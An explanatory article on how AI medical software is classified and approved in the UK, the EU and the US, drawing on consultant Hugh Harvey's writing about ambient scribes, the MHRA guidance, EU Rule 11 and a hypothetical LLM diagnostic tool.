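# Hugh Harvey on how AI medical software is classified and approved in the UK, the EU and the US

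## Who is Hugh Harvey, and when does he say software counts as a medical device?

Hugh Harvey is a former radiologist who founded Hardian Health, a London consultancy that helps companies get medical software approved. Much of his public writing and speaking is about whether a company's software is legally a medical device, a question that firms often consider late. If it is, they need evidence that it is safe and works, a documented process for making it and, for all but the lowest-risk products, usually an outside review before they can sell it. The law covers software that has its own medical purpose and is not part of a physical device. Regulators call this software as a medical device (SaMD), or AIaMD if it uses artificial intelligence.

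Harvey described his career in an interview on the podcast Global Perspectives on Digital Health. He trained in medicine at Imperial College London, finished his specialist training in radiology in 2014 and spent two years researching MRI scans. He then worked for a year at Babylon Health, a British digital health company, and for three months as a consultant radiologist. He was next clinical director of Kheiron Medical for two and a half years. He said Kheiron's deep-learning tool for finding breast cancer on mammograms was the first of its kind in Europe to get a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

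Harvey has a commercial interest in the subject. The Healthtech Podcast, which also interviewed him, lists Hardian's services as clinical validation, regulatory approval, evidence of economic value and protection of intellectual property. Each company that decides its product is a device becomes a possible client. He is open about this and tells listeners they can hire someone else. Most of his claims also concern published rules, so anyone can check them.

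### The steps from idea to market

The UK, the EU and the US have different systems, but a manufacturer takes much the same steps in all three.

The first step is to write down the product's intended use, meaning what it does, for whom, who operates it and in what setting. British and EU law call this the "intended purpose". Harvey compares it to the leaflet in a packet of paracetamol. The intended use of a program that reads mammograms might be to mark suspicious areas on screening images for a radiologist to consider.

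The next step is qualification, or deciding whether the product is a medical device. *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026), from the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), reproduces the British definition. Software is a device if its maker intends it for purposes that include the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease. The mammogram reader qualifies, but the clinic's appointment-booking program does not.

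Classification comes next and puts the device in a risk class, which is I, IIa, IIb or III in the UK and EU, and I, II or III in the US. The class largely determines how much clinical evidence the manufacturer needs and who examines it. Meanwhile the manufacturer sets up a quality management system (QMS), its documented procedures for designing, making and monitoring the device, usually to the international standard ISO 13485. Harvey considers this the best harmonised part of the process. He slightly overstates the harmonisation when he lists Europe among the places that accept the Medical Device Single Audit Program, under which one QMS audit serves several regulators. The program's members are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US, and the EU is only an observer.

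The device must then be authorised. Independent organisations, called approved bodies in the UK and notified bodies in the EU, audit devices above the lowest class, and the manufacturer applies the UKCA or CE mark. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the product itself. Once the device is on sale, the company must keep collecting and analysing safety and performance data, which is called post-market surveillance.

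Nearly everything here depends on the intended use. If the maker of the mammogram program rewrites one sentence of it, so that the software clears normal images without a radiologist looking at them, the same code carries a higher risk and the maker needs stronger evidence.

### Harvey's case for regulation

Harvey reduces regulation to a benefit-risk ratio. An X-ray shows the doctor something useful but adds a small lifetime risk of cancer. AI software may speed up a diagnosis, but it may also give a wrong answer or leak patient data. A manufacturer has to measure both the benefits and the risks and show that the benefits are greater, and it needs more evidence the more it claims for the product.

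Harvey compares certification to learning to drive when addressing founders who see regulation as an obstacle. He says they should expect to certify software before putting it into a hospital, just as people expect to pay for lessons and pass a test before taking a car on the road. The comparison works as a rebuke to people looking for a way round the rules, but it fits less well after the test, because software changes more from month to month than drivers do. A manufacturer that adds a feature may need to have the product assessed again.

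Harvey says regulatory work should take roughly 5 to 10% of a company's overall budget, audits cost £50,000 to £100,000, and a well-run project takes 12 to 18 months. He says he too often meets founders who have raised between one and five million and set aside £10,000 for regulatory work. By his own figures, small firms should probably budget more than 5 to 10%, since that share of £1 million is £50,000 to £100,000, which would pay only for the audit. His figures are a consultant's rules of thumb and aren't based on a survey. Harvey adds that delay builds up "regulatory debt", work that becomes harder the longer a company leaves it, and that certification keeps uncertified competitors out of the market.

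In the same interview, he repeats the saying that regulations are written in blood, but his example is wrong. He describes thalidomide as a drug for high blood pressure and says the FDA exists because of it. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA traces its powers to a 1906 law, and by 1938 Congress had required drug makers to show safety before sale. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up thalidomide's American application in 1960 and 1961. The disaster did push Congress to tighten the law in 1962, which supports Harvey's general point that harm drives regulation.

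### The argument about scribes and summarisers

Deciding whether software is a medical device is easy for a mammogram reader but much harder for software that writes up what doctors have said and done. Harvey makes his most detailed argument about the harder case with Mike Pogose in Hardian Health's *Are LLM-based ambient scribes and clinical summarisers medical devices?* These products use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a structured note. Other products draft a discharge summary from a patient's hospital record, or condense a radiologist's dictated report. A professional is supposed to check each draft and sign it off.

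Harvey and Pogose argue that software that takes over writing clinical documents, such as discharge summaries and radiology reports, should be regulated. The next clinician relies on a discharge summary to learn why the patient was in hospital and what has to happen now, and a radiology report should lead to the right care. If either is wrong or late, a diagnosis or treatment may be too. Writing these documents is also part of a regulated professional's job, and a doctor who kept producing inaccurate ones would face discipline.

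Harvey and Pogose then consider what the software does to the information. Older European guidance, which the MHRA also cites, excludes storage, archiving, communication, "simple search" and lossless compression from device law. Simple search means fetching records by matching labels, as a library catalogue does, and lossless compression means shrinking a file so that the original can be restored exactly. An LLM summary is neither, because the model selects what to keep and rewords it, and the conversation can't be reconstructed from the result. They also cite an EU precedent about software that filtered alarms from bedside monitors. The software did not generate the alarms, but it delayed some of them, which created new information about the patient and was enough to make it a device.

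They next cite the MHRA's general software guidance, under which a program may be a device if it interprets data and the professional does not review the raw data. They argue that people buy a summariser so that they don't have to reread the record or replay the recording. Human sign-off does not exempt a summariser, they say, because the AI tools already in use in radiology and pathology also produce outputs for a human to approve, and those are all devices. They reach the same conclusion for the US, where they find that summarisers fail three of the FDA's four criteria for exempt decision-support software.

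This is persuasive as a description of the technology, but the legal argument has a gap. A product is not a device merely because it falls outside the list of exempt functions. In the guidance that Harvey and Pogose quote, software that alters medical information "could" be a device if it does so for a medical purpose, and the newer EU guidance, MDCG 2019-11, has the same condition. Their argument therefore depends on their first claim, that the documents have a medical purpose in the legal sense.

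The fact that regulated professionals do a task does not establish this. Doctors certify causes of death, for example, but software that fills in the certificate does not diagnose or treat anyone. Harvey and Pogose also overstate the premise when they write that only accredited professionals may produce clinical documents. They mention that NHS medical secretaries need secretarial qualifications, which shows that people with no clinical licence already help to prepare these documents for a clinician to approve. Defining the purpose as passing clinical information from one person to another does not help either, because plain "communication" is on the exempt list.

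Their argument is stronger on selection, because deciding which of a patient's remarks matter is close to clinical judgement, whether a person or software does it. This probably matters more for some products than others. A doctor checking a scribe's note may notice what is missing because they were in the room an hour earlier, but they may never have seen half of the two weeks of records behind a discharge summary.

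### What the British authorities decided

For a time, official guidance in England supported Harvey's view. The MHRA's February 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology gave, as an example of "high" functionality, generative AI that summarises a transcript into the patient's record to help with decisions about care. Harvey complained that the regulator had hidden this on page 27 of a 52-page document. NHS England issued its own guidance in April. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported NHS England's advice that products which only generate transcripts were "likely not medical devices", while those using generative AI for processing or summarisation likely were, and needed registration with the MHRA.

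Not all suppliers acted on this. The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* describes a search for AI scribes on sale to UK clinicians in November 2025. The search found 118 products, and suppliers explicitly claimed that nine of them were Class I devices.

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA set a different boundary for what counts as a medical device. Its guidance on ambient voice technology, the official name for scribes and similar software, gives nine examples. The table compares them with the results of applying NHS England's earlier wording to the same products.

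| Product | NHS England, April 2025 | MHRA, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a consultation | Likely not a device | Not a device |
| Summary of a consultation, for a clinician to review | Likely a device | Not a device |
| Draft letter or discharge summary using the patient's record, for review | Likely a device | Not a device |
| Structured lists, or clinical codes matched to terms spoken aloud, for review | Likely a device if generative AI does the processing | Not a device |
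| Summary with suggested diagnoses or treatments | Likely a device | Device |
| Plain summary, advertised as guiding diagnosis | Likely a device | Device |
| Software that orders tests without a clinician's approval | Likely a device | Device |

The MHRA rejects the first premise of Harvey and Pogose almost directly. It says that use in a medical setting does not make a product a device, and that a record of a clinical discussion has no inherent medical purpose, however useful it may be to clinicians. Whether a product is a device depends on the manufacturer's intention, as shown in its labelling, instructions and advertising. Two of the nine examples have the same function, but one is a device only because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product if its sales material implies that it is for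 diagnosis.

The examples do not settle one disagreement. The MHRA says a summary stays administrative as long as the maker does not intend it to offer anything beyond what came up in the consultation. That test concerns what the software adds, but Harvey and Pogose worry at least as much about what it leaves out. A note that omits a patient's passing mention of chest pain could do harm even though it contains nothing new.

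Doctors have since raised the same objection. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice technologies as medical devices*, the Royal College of Physicians calls these products "inference machines" that judge what is important enough to record. It fears that similar tools will face different rules depending on how they are marketed, and that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the blame for errors.

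Whether the MHRA changed its position is disputed. The legislation has not changed, and Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), a law firm's briefing, presents the guidance as a clarification of how existing law applies. But according to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, another law firm's account, the MHRA revised its mental health guidance on the same day to match, and NHS England removed its own explanation of the device rules. A supplier that read the official documents in 2025 had some reason to register its summariser as a device.

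The industry thinks the earlier position covered too much software. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, warned a national commission on AI in healthcare about "over-classification", where rules meant for diagnostic tools are applied to low-risk and general-purpose software (techUK, 2026). Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) describes most scribes as administrative tools and objects to a framework that puts identical requirements on a scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm. The general worry is fair, because paperwork costs money and Bristows says the uncertainty delayed adoption in the NHS. But "identical" is an overstatement. NHS England had asked suppliers on its registry for Class I registration, the lowest tier, which involves no audit by an approved body, while an imaging algorithm that supports diagnosis would normally need one.

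Nobody yet has good evidence on how much harm scribes do. Mills & Reeve report that on 6 August 2026 England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened an investigation into the use of scribes in hospitals, and that it expects to publish in summer 2027.

The MHRA's guidance also applies only in Great Britain, and it is not binding law even there. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation (EU MDR), and Bristows notes that the EU has issued no definitive guidance on scribes. Intended use is decisive in the EU too. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, a consultancy's summary of the revised EU guidance, identical software may or may not be a device depending on the claims made for it. Some manufacturers do seek certification. *Tandem's AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* announces that Tandem Health's scribe passed a notified body's review as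 a medical device. This shows that a scribe can be certified under the EU MDR, but not that every scribe must be. Harvey and Pogose's conclusion is therefore still arguable in the EU, while the MHRA now disagrees with them about plain summarisers in Great Britain.

### How much a clinician's check is worth

A clinician reviews the output of each of the five products that the MHRA treats as administrative, and much of their safety now depends on that review. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to NHS leaders the same day, the two bodies told hospitals that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving what the software produces.

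Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* criticises this kind of safeguard. It was written by Ankeet Tanna, a consultant at the firm, not by Harvey. Tanna is writing about AI medical devices in general and argues that manufacturers have come to use the "clinician in the loop" to move risk from their products to their users. An AI suggestion sways the person checking it, especially if that person is short of time. Manufacturers often don't make clear whether clinicians should rely on the output or form their own view first, so a clinician who acts on an error may be liable. When software does the routine work, clinicians lose the skills they need to check it. Checking also takes up some of the time the product was meant to save.

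The article offers no measurements, but sources with no commercial interest describe the same problems. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns in a brief that when a system rarely errs, clinicians grow less vigilant and may miss the few errors it makes. They also tend to over-rely on it under time pressure, which is known as automation bias. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, reports a scholar named Price's argument that rushed health systems leave little room for careful oversight, especially where money is short. *Clinician in the loop* (2026), by David Toro-Tobon and colleagues in the BMJ, illustrates the liability problem with a thyroid scan on which the doctor sees a harmless cyst but the AI flags probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding it means extra paperwork and, if the AI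 was right, harm to the patient.

Tanna proposes three remedies. Designers should build tools that work alongside clinicians instead of adding a checking step at the end. Some AI should run in the background, like the software from Oxipit, a Hardian client, which reports normal chest X-rays by itself while people audit a sample. And manufacturers with good enough evidence should claim outright that clinicians can rely on the output. The last two generally mean a higher risk class and more regulatory work, which Hardian sells, but readers can accept Tanna's account of the problem without accepting the remedies.

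Under the MHRA's guidance, however, a scribe's maker would put the product's administrative status in doubt by telling doctors they could rely on its summaries without reading them. Bristows thinks software that files notes without review is probably a device already. The cheapest course for the maker is to keep the review step in the instructions, whether or not busy doctors have time for it.

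## How does AI software reach the British market, and what does Harvey find missing?

The main law on medical devices in Great Britain is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. It is still based on EU directives from the 1990s, when most medical software came inside a scanner or a monitor. The EU replaced those directives in May 2021 with the stricter EU MDR, but Britain had left by then and kept the old rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

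Hardian Health's *Regulatory requirements for SaMD across jurisdictions*, by Ana Ribeiro, outlines the British route. The manufacturer certifies Class I software itself but needs an approved body's certificate for the three higher classes. For every class, it then applies the UKCA mark and registers with the MHRA. A manufacturer based abroad must appoint a UK Responsible Person to register the device and deal with the MHRA on its behalf.

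### The "direct diagnosis" test

The law classes software as an "active" device, along with powered equipment. An active device belongs in Class I unless a specific rule puts it higher. For AI, the most important of these rules covers devices that allow "direct diagnosis" or monitor vital processes such as breathing, and puts them in Class IIa or above. Under European guidance on the old directives, a device allows direct diagnosis if it provides the diagnosis by itself or gives decisive information for it.

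A program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram probably meets that test, because the radiologist may decide whether to recall the patient based on the mark. An app that asks about symptoms and lists possible causes to discuss with a doctor probably doesn't, so it stays in Class I. But the app could do serious harm if it leaves a heart attack off the list and the user stays at home.

The EU has since tightened its own test. Hardian Health's *Regulation of Digital Mental Health Technologies*, by Felicity Lock, compares the British and EU rules for mental health software. Many of these products are Class I in Great Britain, so their makers can certify them themselves. Under the EU MDR, almost all of them are at least Class IIa and need a notified body's review.

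### What self-certification leaves unchecked

In Hardian Health's *The mini-QMS for Class I SaMD and AIaMD* (2026), Kristina Melakh lists five steps for registering a Class I device. The manufacturer confirms that its product is a Class I medical device, then picks a code from an international list of device types. It completes a technical file, signs a declaration that the product meets the legal requirements, and registers with the MHRA for a fee.

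The company does all of this itself. The file must cover the software's design, testing, risks and clinical evidence, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the product goes on sale. No outsider has to confirm the class either. A company that interprets "direct diagnosis" too much in its own favour therefore also avoids the audit that might have caught the mistake.

British law doesn't require a certified QMS for Class I either. Melakh says the EU expects 13 kinds of process even from Class I manufacturers, including supplier control and product design. For Britain, Melakh recommends a "mini-QMS", a short set of procedures for design, risk, clinical evaluation, complaints and surveillance. Without one, a company that updates its software or has to investigate an accident has no record of how it made its earlier decisions. The advice is sensible, and Hardian sells what Melakh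 recommends.

The MHRA can act after a product reaches the market. Lock notes that it has removed some mental health products because their makers couldn't show that they complied. But ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, told an official inquiry that enforcement for self-declared devices had been "especially low-visibility". Its complaint deserves some weight because its own members would face stricter enforcement.

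ABHI also explains that bad software is harder to catch than a broken implant because it does harm indirectly, through misleading outputs, bias, too much trust from its users or a gradual loss of accuracy. A hospital may never trace a late diagnosis back to the software.

### Why most companies rely on the CE mark

A manufacturer can also sell in Great Britain with a CE mark. The MHRA's consultation document *Medical devices regulations* describes this as acceptance "without any domestic pre-market review". The company still registers with the MHRA, but no British auditor looks at the product. According to the MHRA, around 90% of the medical devices used in Great Britain are CE marked.

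In 2021, Harvey wrote in Hardian Health's *UK medical device regulations* that nobody wants to go through approval twice, because it costs too much and takes too long. He told Nicholls, in *Post-Brexit worries for UK healthcare*, that the UK was "too small a market to set its own standards", and that if it required separate approval, some manufacturers might withdraw their products and hospitals would have to change brands.

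This is convincing for AI that needs an audit, because a successful CE audit gives access to the EU, Northern Ireland and Great Britain, while a UKCA audit gives access only to Great Britain. For much low-risk software, though, the incentive favours the UKCA mark. A British start-up can certify a symptom app for that mark within months, but it may need a notified body before it can sell the same app in France. The 90% figure also counts gloves and syringes, so it isn't conclusive evidence of how AI companies choose.

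When Harvey wrote, Britain was due to stop accepting CE marks in June 2023. He joked that the NHS would collapse into "the bronze age of medicine", but admitted that nobody would let that happen. The government later extended the deadline. Ribeiro's guide gives the new date as "at least" 30 June 2030, while Hill's *MHRA Publishes Draft Statutory Instrument for Future Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (2026) gives June 2028 or June 2030, depending on the device.

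On 21 October 2026 the government went further and said it would accept CE marks indefinitely. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the plan covers devices that meet current EU regulations and still needs legislation and Parliament's approval. InnoScot Health welcomes the plan in *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices* because companies will not need both marks after 2030. The old dates remain law for now, but the plan is roughly what Harvey asked for five years earlier.

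### Too few auditors and a stretched regulator

Harvey's 2021 article responds to a report by the Regulatory Horizons Council, a committee that advised the government on regulating new technology. The council wanted more approved bodies, and Harvey agreed that there was a bottleneck. He wrote that Britain had three approved bodies, some with waiting lists of 12 to 18 months, while the EU had about 20 notified bodies working under its new law. Such a wait could double the length of a well-run project, which he puts at 12 to 18 months.

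He blamed the shortage on Brexit, and thought it odd to create more British auditors when the government could let European ones approve devices for the UK. He overstated the problem when he said that British manufacturers can't use the EU's notified bodies. Those bodies certify products from any country, and Great Britain was still accepting their certificates, so a London company could hire a German auditor and sell at home.

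His count is also out of date. *Same old, same old but different*, an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, reports the approval of DEKRA, the first new auditing body in the UK since Brexit. The MHRA appointed three more in August 2023. Indefinite acceptance of CE marks should further ease the pressure on these bodies, because fewer manufacturers will need a British audit.

But the approved bodies may end up with harder work. In July 2025 the MHRA said it wanted the UKCA route to concentrate on innovative products, including AI, that are entering their first market anywhere. An auditor assessing one of these products has no earlier approval to rely on and needs people who understand both the software and the medicine.

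Harvey was just as worried about the MHRA. Before Brexit, he wrote, it had the fairly easy job of accepting devices that Europe had approved, but now it had to run its own system. He accused the government of cutting a quarter of the agency's staff so that it could later announce "increased" funding that only restored the old level. The MHRA was planning job cuts at the time, after losing income from its European medicines work, but Harvey gives no source for the figure, and his claim about the funding announcement is satire.

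### Hardian's attempt to count AI devices

Hardian Health's *How many AI-enabled medical devices are approved for use in the UK?* (2025) describes how Joe Antoun, another Hardian consultant, tried in January 2025 to count the AI medical devices on the British market. The American figure was easy to find because the FDA publishes a list, which then had 1,016 entries.

Antoun could search the MHRA's public register by manufacturer, risk class and device type, but it didn't show product names. Siemens, which makes scanners and their software, had 1,246 registered devices. Limiting the search to Class IIa left 17 category codes, with labels such as "X-ray image interpretive software". Each code might cover several products, and there was no code for AI. Antoun concluded that "we don't know and we have no way of finding out".

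That slightly overstates the problem. Anyone doing research can search for suppliers and read what they claim, as researchers later did for the preprint on AI scribes, and Hardian itself was building a database, HaRi, from public information. But a doctor shouldn't have to do research to learn whether a product is legally on sale. Antoun's main complaint is that the register gave no intended use either. Two programs that analyse chest X-rays may be approved for different jobs, such as putting urgent scans at the top of the queue or ruling out disease, and the hospital has to rely on the supplier to say which one it is buying.

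Antoun blames the MHRA's lack of resources. Harvey had mocked the same gap in 2021, when the Regulatory Horizons Council recommended a device database as if it were a new idea. He overrated the European alternative, which he expected to open soon. More than three years later, Antoun wrote that the EU still did not require manufacturers to use it.

### What the MHRA's software programme has produced

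The MHRA has had a plan for most of these problems since September 2021, when it launched the Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme. The programme's eleven work packages include deciding which software is a device, putting it in the right class, setting the requirements it must meet before sale, monitoring it afterwards and protecting it from hackers. Three are specific to AI. AI Rigour deals with evidence and bias, Project Glass Box with whether people can interpret an AI's output, and Project Ship of Theseus with products that change after approval.

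The MHRA has so far produced guidance, but no new law, on whether software qualifies as a medical device. Under its February 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, a product is a device if it has a medical purpose and "high" functionality, which depends on what it does with information. Storing data or showing fixed pages, like chapters of a digital book, is "low" functionality, while personalised output and processing with AI are "high". The guidance includes 29 worked examples.

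Harvey's complaint about page 27 of this document is fair, because a company making scribes for family doctors had no obvious reason to open guidance on mental health. Lock was much more positive, calling the guidance "a huge step forwards" and urging manufacturers in other fields to read it as a sign of the regulator's thinking. On plain summaries, it was a reliable guide to that thinking only until July 2026.

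The law on surveillance has changed. MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations* (2026) sets out the rules that came into force on 16 June 2025, which apply to medical devices in general. They specify what a manufacturer's monitoring system must contain and how it collects data. Manufacturers also have wider duties to report serious incidents, must consider corrective action to prevent another one, and must review their data periodically. The rules will help when someone notices an incident, but ABHI's point about indirect harm still applies, because a program that slowly gets worse may never produce an incident that anyone reports.

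The output for AI is again guidance and principles, some of which the MHRA wrote with its American and Canadian counterparts. In the MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the government says the general safety requirements already cover bias, and that AI Rigour will provide guidance on it. An approved body can ask a manufacturer whether its skin cancer detector works on dark skin, but nobody has to ask this before a Class I product goes on sale.

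### The draft law, and the software it leaves in Class I

In May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations on what manufacturers must do before they sell a device. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two changes that bear on Harvey's complaints. Each device would need a unique identifier, which the manufacturer would submit to the MHRA. The identifier would make it possible to match a product to its registration, but the public could not learn from it alone what the product is for.

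The draft would also introduce change control plans for software. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026) explains that a software change can currently lead to a fresh assessment and recertification, so manufacturers delay updates. A manufacturer could instead list the changes it expects to make, have an approved body agree the plan once, and then make those changes without being certified again. For instance, a company might plan to retrain its mammogram reader on images from a new make of scanner.

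The government had earlier planned to move much software into higher classes. Latham & Watkins find that most of it would stay in Class I under the draft. If they are right, the symptom app would still reach patients with no outside review. Hill Dickinson report that some critics see software classification as a possible omission from the draft. The gap between Britain and the EU may narrow anyway, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move some software down to Class I.

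The table separates the rules in force in early December 2026 from those the government or its advisers have only proposed.

| Subject | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| CE-marked devices | Accepted until June 2028 or June 2030 | Accepted indefinitely if they meet current EU regulations |
| Australian, Canadian and US approvals | No general route | A faster route for eligible devices, expected in 2028 |
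| Class of most medical software | Class I unless it allows direct diagnosis or another rule applies | Still generally Class I |
| Software updates | May need recertification above Class I | Changes within an agreed plan need no recertification |
| Device identifiers | Not compulsory | Compulsory, and submitted to the MHRA |
| Monitoring after sale | Stronger general rules since June 2025 | More regular performance reports for AI devices |

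The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the new rules to be adopted in December 2026 and to apply from June 2027. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, adds that general medical devices would have a three-year transition, so some of the old requirements could last until 2030.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The government also set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, to propose a future framework for AI specifically. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, makes 44 recommendations and covers who is accountable and how hospitals manage AI, as well as device law.

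Several of them deal with products that keep changing. HTN reports that the Commission wants the MHRA to authorise planned changes in advance, much as the draft regulations would allow. The Commission also wants staged authorisation, in which a new product would start in hospitals that can show they are ready to manage AI, with extra controls on risk. Evidence from those hospitals would then support a full authorisation. This might help a small company that can't prove its product works in practice until a hospital uses it. It also means that the product would be used on some patients before the evidence is complete, so their safety would depend heavily on how well those first hospitals monitor it.

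The Commission also recommends more regular reporting on how AI devices perform, which is closer to ABHI's concern than incident reports are. On openness, its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, says in *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* that patients want to know when AI is used and who is accountable if it goes wrong. Antoun asked for something narrower and easier to test, a public register of each product's name and intended use.

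On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out delivery priorities and "initial next steps", but acceptance does not change what a manufacturer has to do. Introducing its article *Reading between the lines* on its *Insights* page, Hardian Health says the MHRA's framework "hasn't changed much" since Brexit and asks whether the acceptance will bring "much-needed reform". Its description of the framework is fair for the rules before sale, but leaves out the 2025 law on post-market surveillance.

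Funding is the obvious obstacle, because staged authorisation and regular performance reports would both give the MHRA more to review. The Regulatory Horizons Council had also recommended a long-term funding commitment so that the agency could regulate AI properly, but HTN reported in 2025 that the government accepted this only "in principle".

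## How does the EU classify and certify AI software, and where does Harvey see the difficulty?

Britain still uses the "direct diagnosis" test, but the EU MDR replaced it with a classification rule written for software, called Rule 11.

### What Rule 11 requires

Rule 11 classifies software by what people do with its output. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is also Class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is Class I.

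Very little software falls into that last category, because almost any program with a medical purpose provides information that someone uses to diagnose or treat. The main official guide is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), usually known as MDCG 2019-11, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the EU's member states. One of the guide's few Class I examples is an app that helps people conceive by working out their fertile days. A symptom checker would normally be at least Class IIa, since its list of possible causes informs a diagnosis.

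Harvey and Pogose apply the same reasoning to AI summarisers in Hardian Health's article on scribes. They say a summariser is arguably Class I in Britain, because it gives no direct diagnosis, but may be Class II in the EU, where Rule 11 applies because doctors use discharge summaries to decide on treatment. The British classification is out of date now that the MHRA does not treat plain summarisers as devices, and the EU one applies only if a summariser is a device.

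### The grid in the EU guidance

MDCG 2019-11 also contains a grid to help manufacturers choose between the three higher classes. The grid comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators try to align their rules. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revised version of the guidance on 17 June 2025.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
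|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Non-serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

Software "drives" management if it helps with a diagnosis or guides the next step in care, and "informs" management if it only supplies options or background. A program that reads brain scans to decide how to treat a stroke is Class III, and one that diagnoses depression by scoring a patient's symptoms is Class IIb. A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a cancer doctor is only Class IIa, because the doctor makes the choice.

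The chemotherapy example shows that the grid can be more lenient than the law. Under Rule 11, the class depends on the harm a decision may cause, and the wrong chemotherapy can kill. Under the grid, it also depends on how heavily the decision relies on the software. That is a sensible way to judge risk, but the guidance is not legally binding, and a notified body may read the rule more strictly.

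### Harvey's imaginary "MedGPT"

Harvey and Pogose worked through a full example in Hardian Health's *How to get ChatGPT regulatory approved as a medical device* (2023). Their example was MedGPT, a hypothetical LLM-based program that uses a curated medical database, the patient's record and a transcript of the consultation to suggest the three most likely diagnoses to a doctor.

They begin by narrowing MedGPT's intended use. Only qualified doctors may use it, and only for adult outpatients whose condition is not critical or immediately life-threatening. They exclude emergency care, obstetrics and psychiatry. The doctor may use the list for help but must not rely on it for a formal diagnosis. These limits make the product less impressive than a chatbot that answers anything, but they reduce the evidence needed, because the manufacturer has to produce evidence for every use it claims.

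Harvey and Pogose conclude that MedGPT would probably be Class IIa, because it only informs the doctor's decision. The grid supports this, since everything in its "informs" column is Class IIa. They also cite a precedent, the symptom checker Ada Assess, which had a Class IIa CE mark.

The wording of Rule 11 makes this result less certain. Suppose a man of 60 sees his doctor about indigestion and tiredness. MedGPT suggests reflux, an ulcer and anaemia but leaves out stomach cancer, and the doctor sends him home with tablets. The tumour may have spread by the time anyone finds it, an irreversible deterioration that points to Class III. Excluding life-threatening conditions does not solve the problem, because the doctor does not yet know what the patient has.

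MedGPT may also be in the wrong column, because a ranked list of likely diagnoses looks like an aid to diagnosis. That would count as driving management and put the product in Class IIb for critical conditions. The guidance assigns Class IIb to an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and guides a doctor's diagnosis. Harvey and Pogose state in the intended use that MedGPT does not drive management, but under EU law the intended purpose also depends on the sales material. It would be hard to sell a diagnostic assistant without suggesting that it helps doctors diagnose. Class IIa is a defensible reading of the guidance, but a cautious company would plan for IIb.

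### Why they thought approval was a long way off

The class was the easier part. Harvey and Pogose thought that approval was "most likely impossible" in 2023, and they identified three major hurdles.

One difficulty was the medical database. Papers go out of date, some are biased, and the best treatment or most likely diagnosis differs between countries. Someone would have to select and check all this material, pay for access to much of it and convert some of it into a computer-readable form.

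Another problem was the language model itself. MedGPT would send its questions to a model owned by another company, such as OpenAI, which had not published how it built or tested the model and could change or withdraw it without warning. Engineers call such a component "software of unknown provenance". Harvey and Pogose wrote that no system with an LLM at its core would win approval until a developer supplied the missing documentation. That is probably too strict, because IEC 62304, the main standard for medical software development, allows such components if the manufacturer specifies what they must do and controls the risks. But the risks are hard to control if the supplier can replace the model without warning. In their later article on scribes, Harvey and Pogose suggest adapting an open-source model, so that the manufacturer can keep using the same version.

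Harvey and Pogose expected clinical validation to be the largest hurdle. The manufacturer would have to show that MedGPT's suggestions were at least as good as doctors', across every condition and type of patient in its intended use. Experts would need to agree on acceptable answers for a huge number of cases, and ideally the software would not change during the study. The manufacturer might then have to repeat the study in each country where it wanted to sell. They estimated that the whole project would take several years and cost millions.

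Harvey made a related argument that year in *Nature Medicine*, with Stephen Gilbert and three other authors. *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* argued that chatbots used in patient care fall under device law and that the models of the time were too unreliable to be approved. Both pieces are now useful mainly as a record of what specialists thought in 2023.

### The first approved language model

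Two years later, a German product called Prof. Valmed received a CE mark. Hardian Health, which hosted a webinar with the product's founders, calls this the world's first regulatory clearance for an LLM as a medical device. Prof. Valmed supports healthcare professionals' decisions with answers drawn from a curated collection of medical documents, a design similar to MedGPT's. It is in Class IIb, one class above the Class IIa that Harvey and Pogose reached for their imaginary product. This suggests that Class IIa was optimistic, but it doesn't prove them wrong because the two products have different intended uses.

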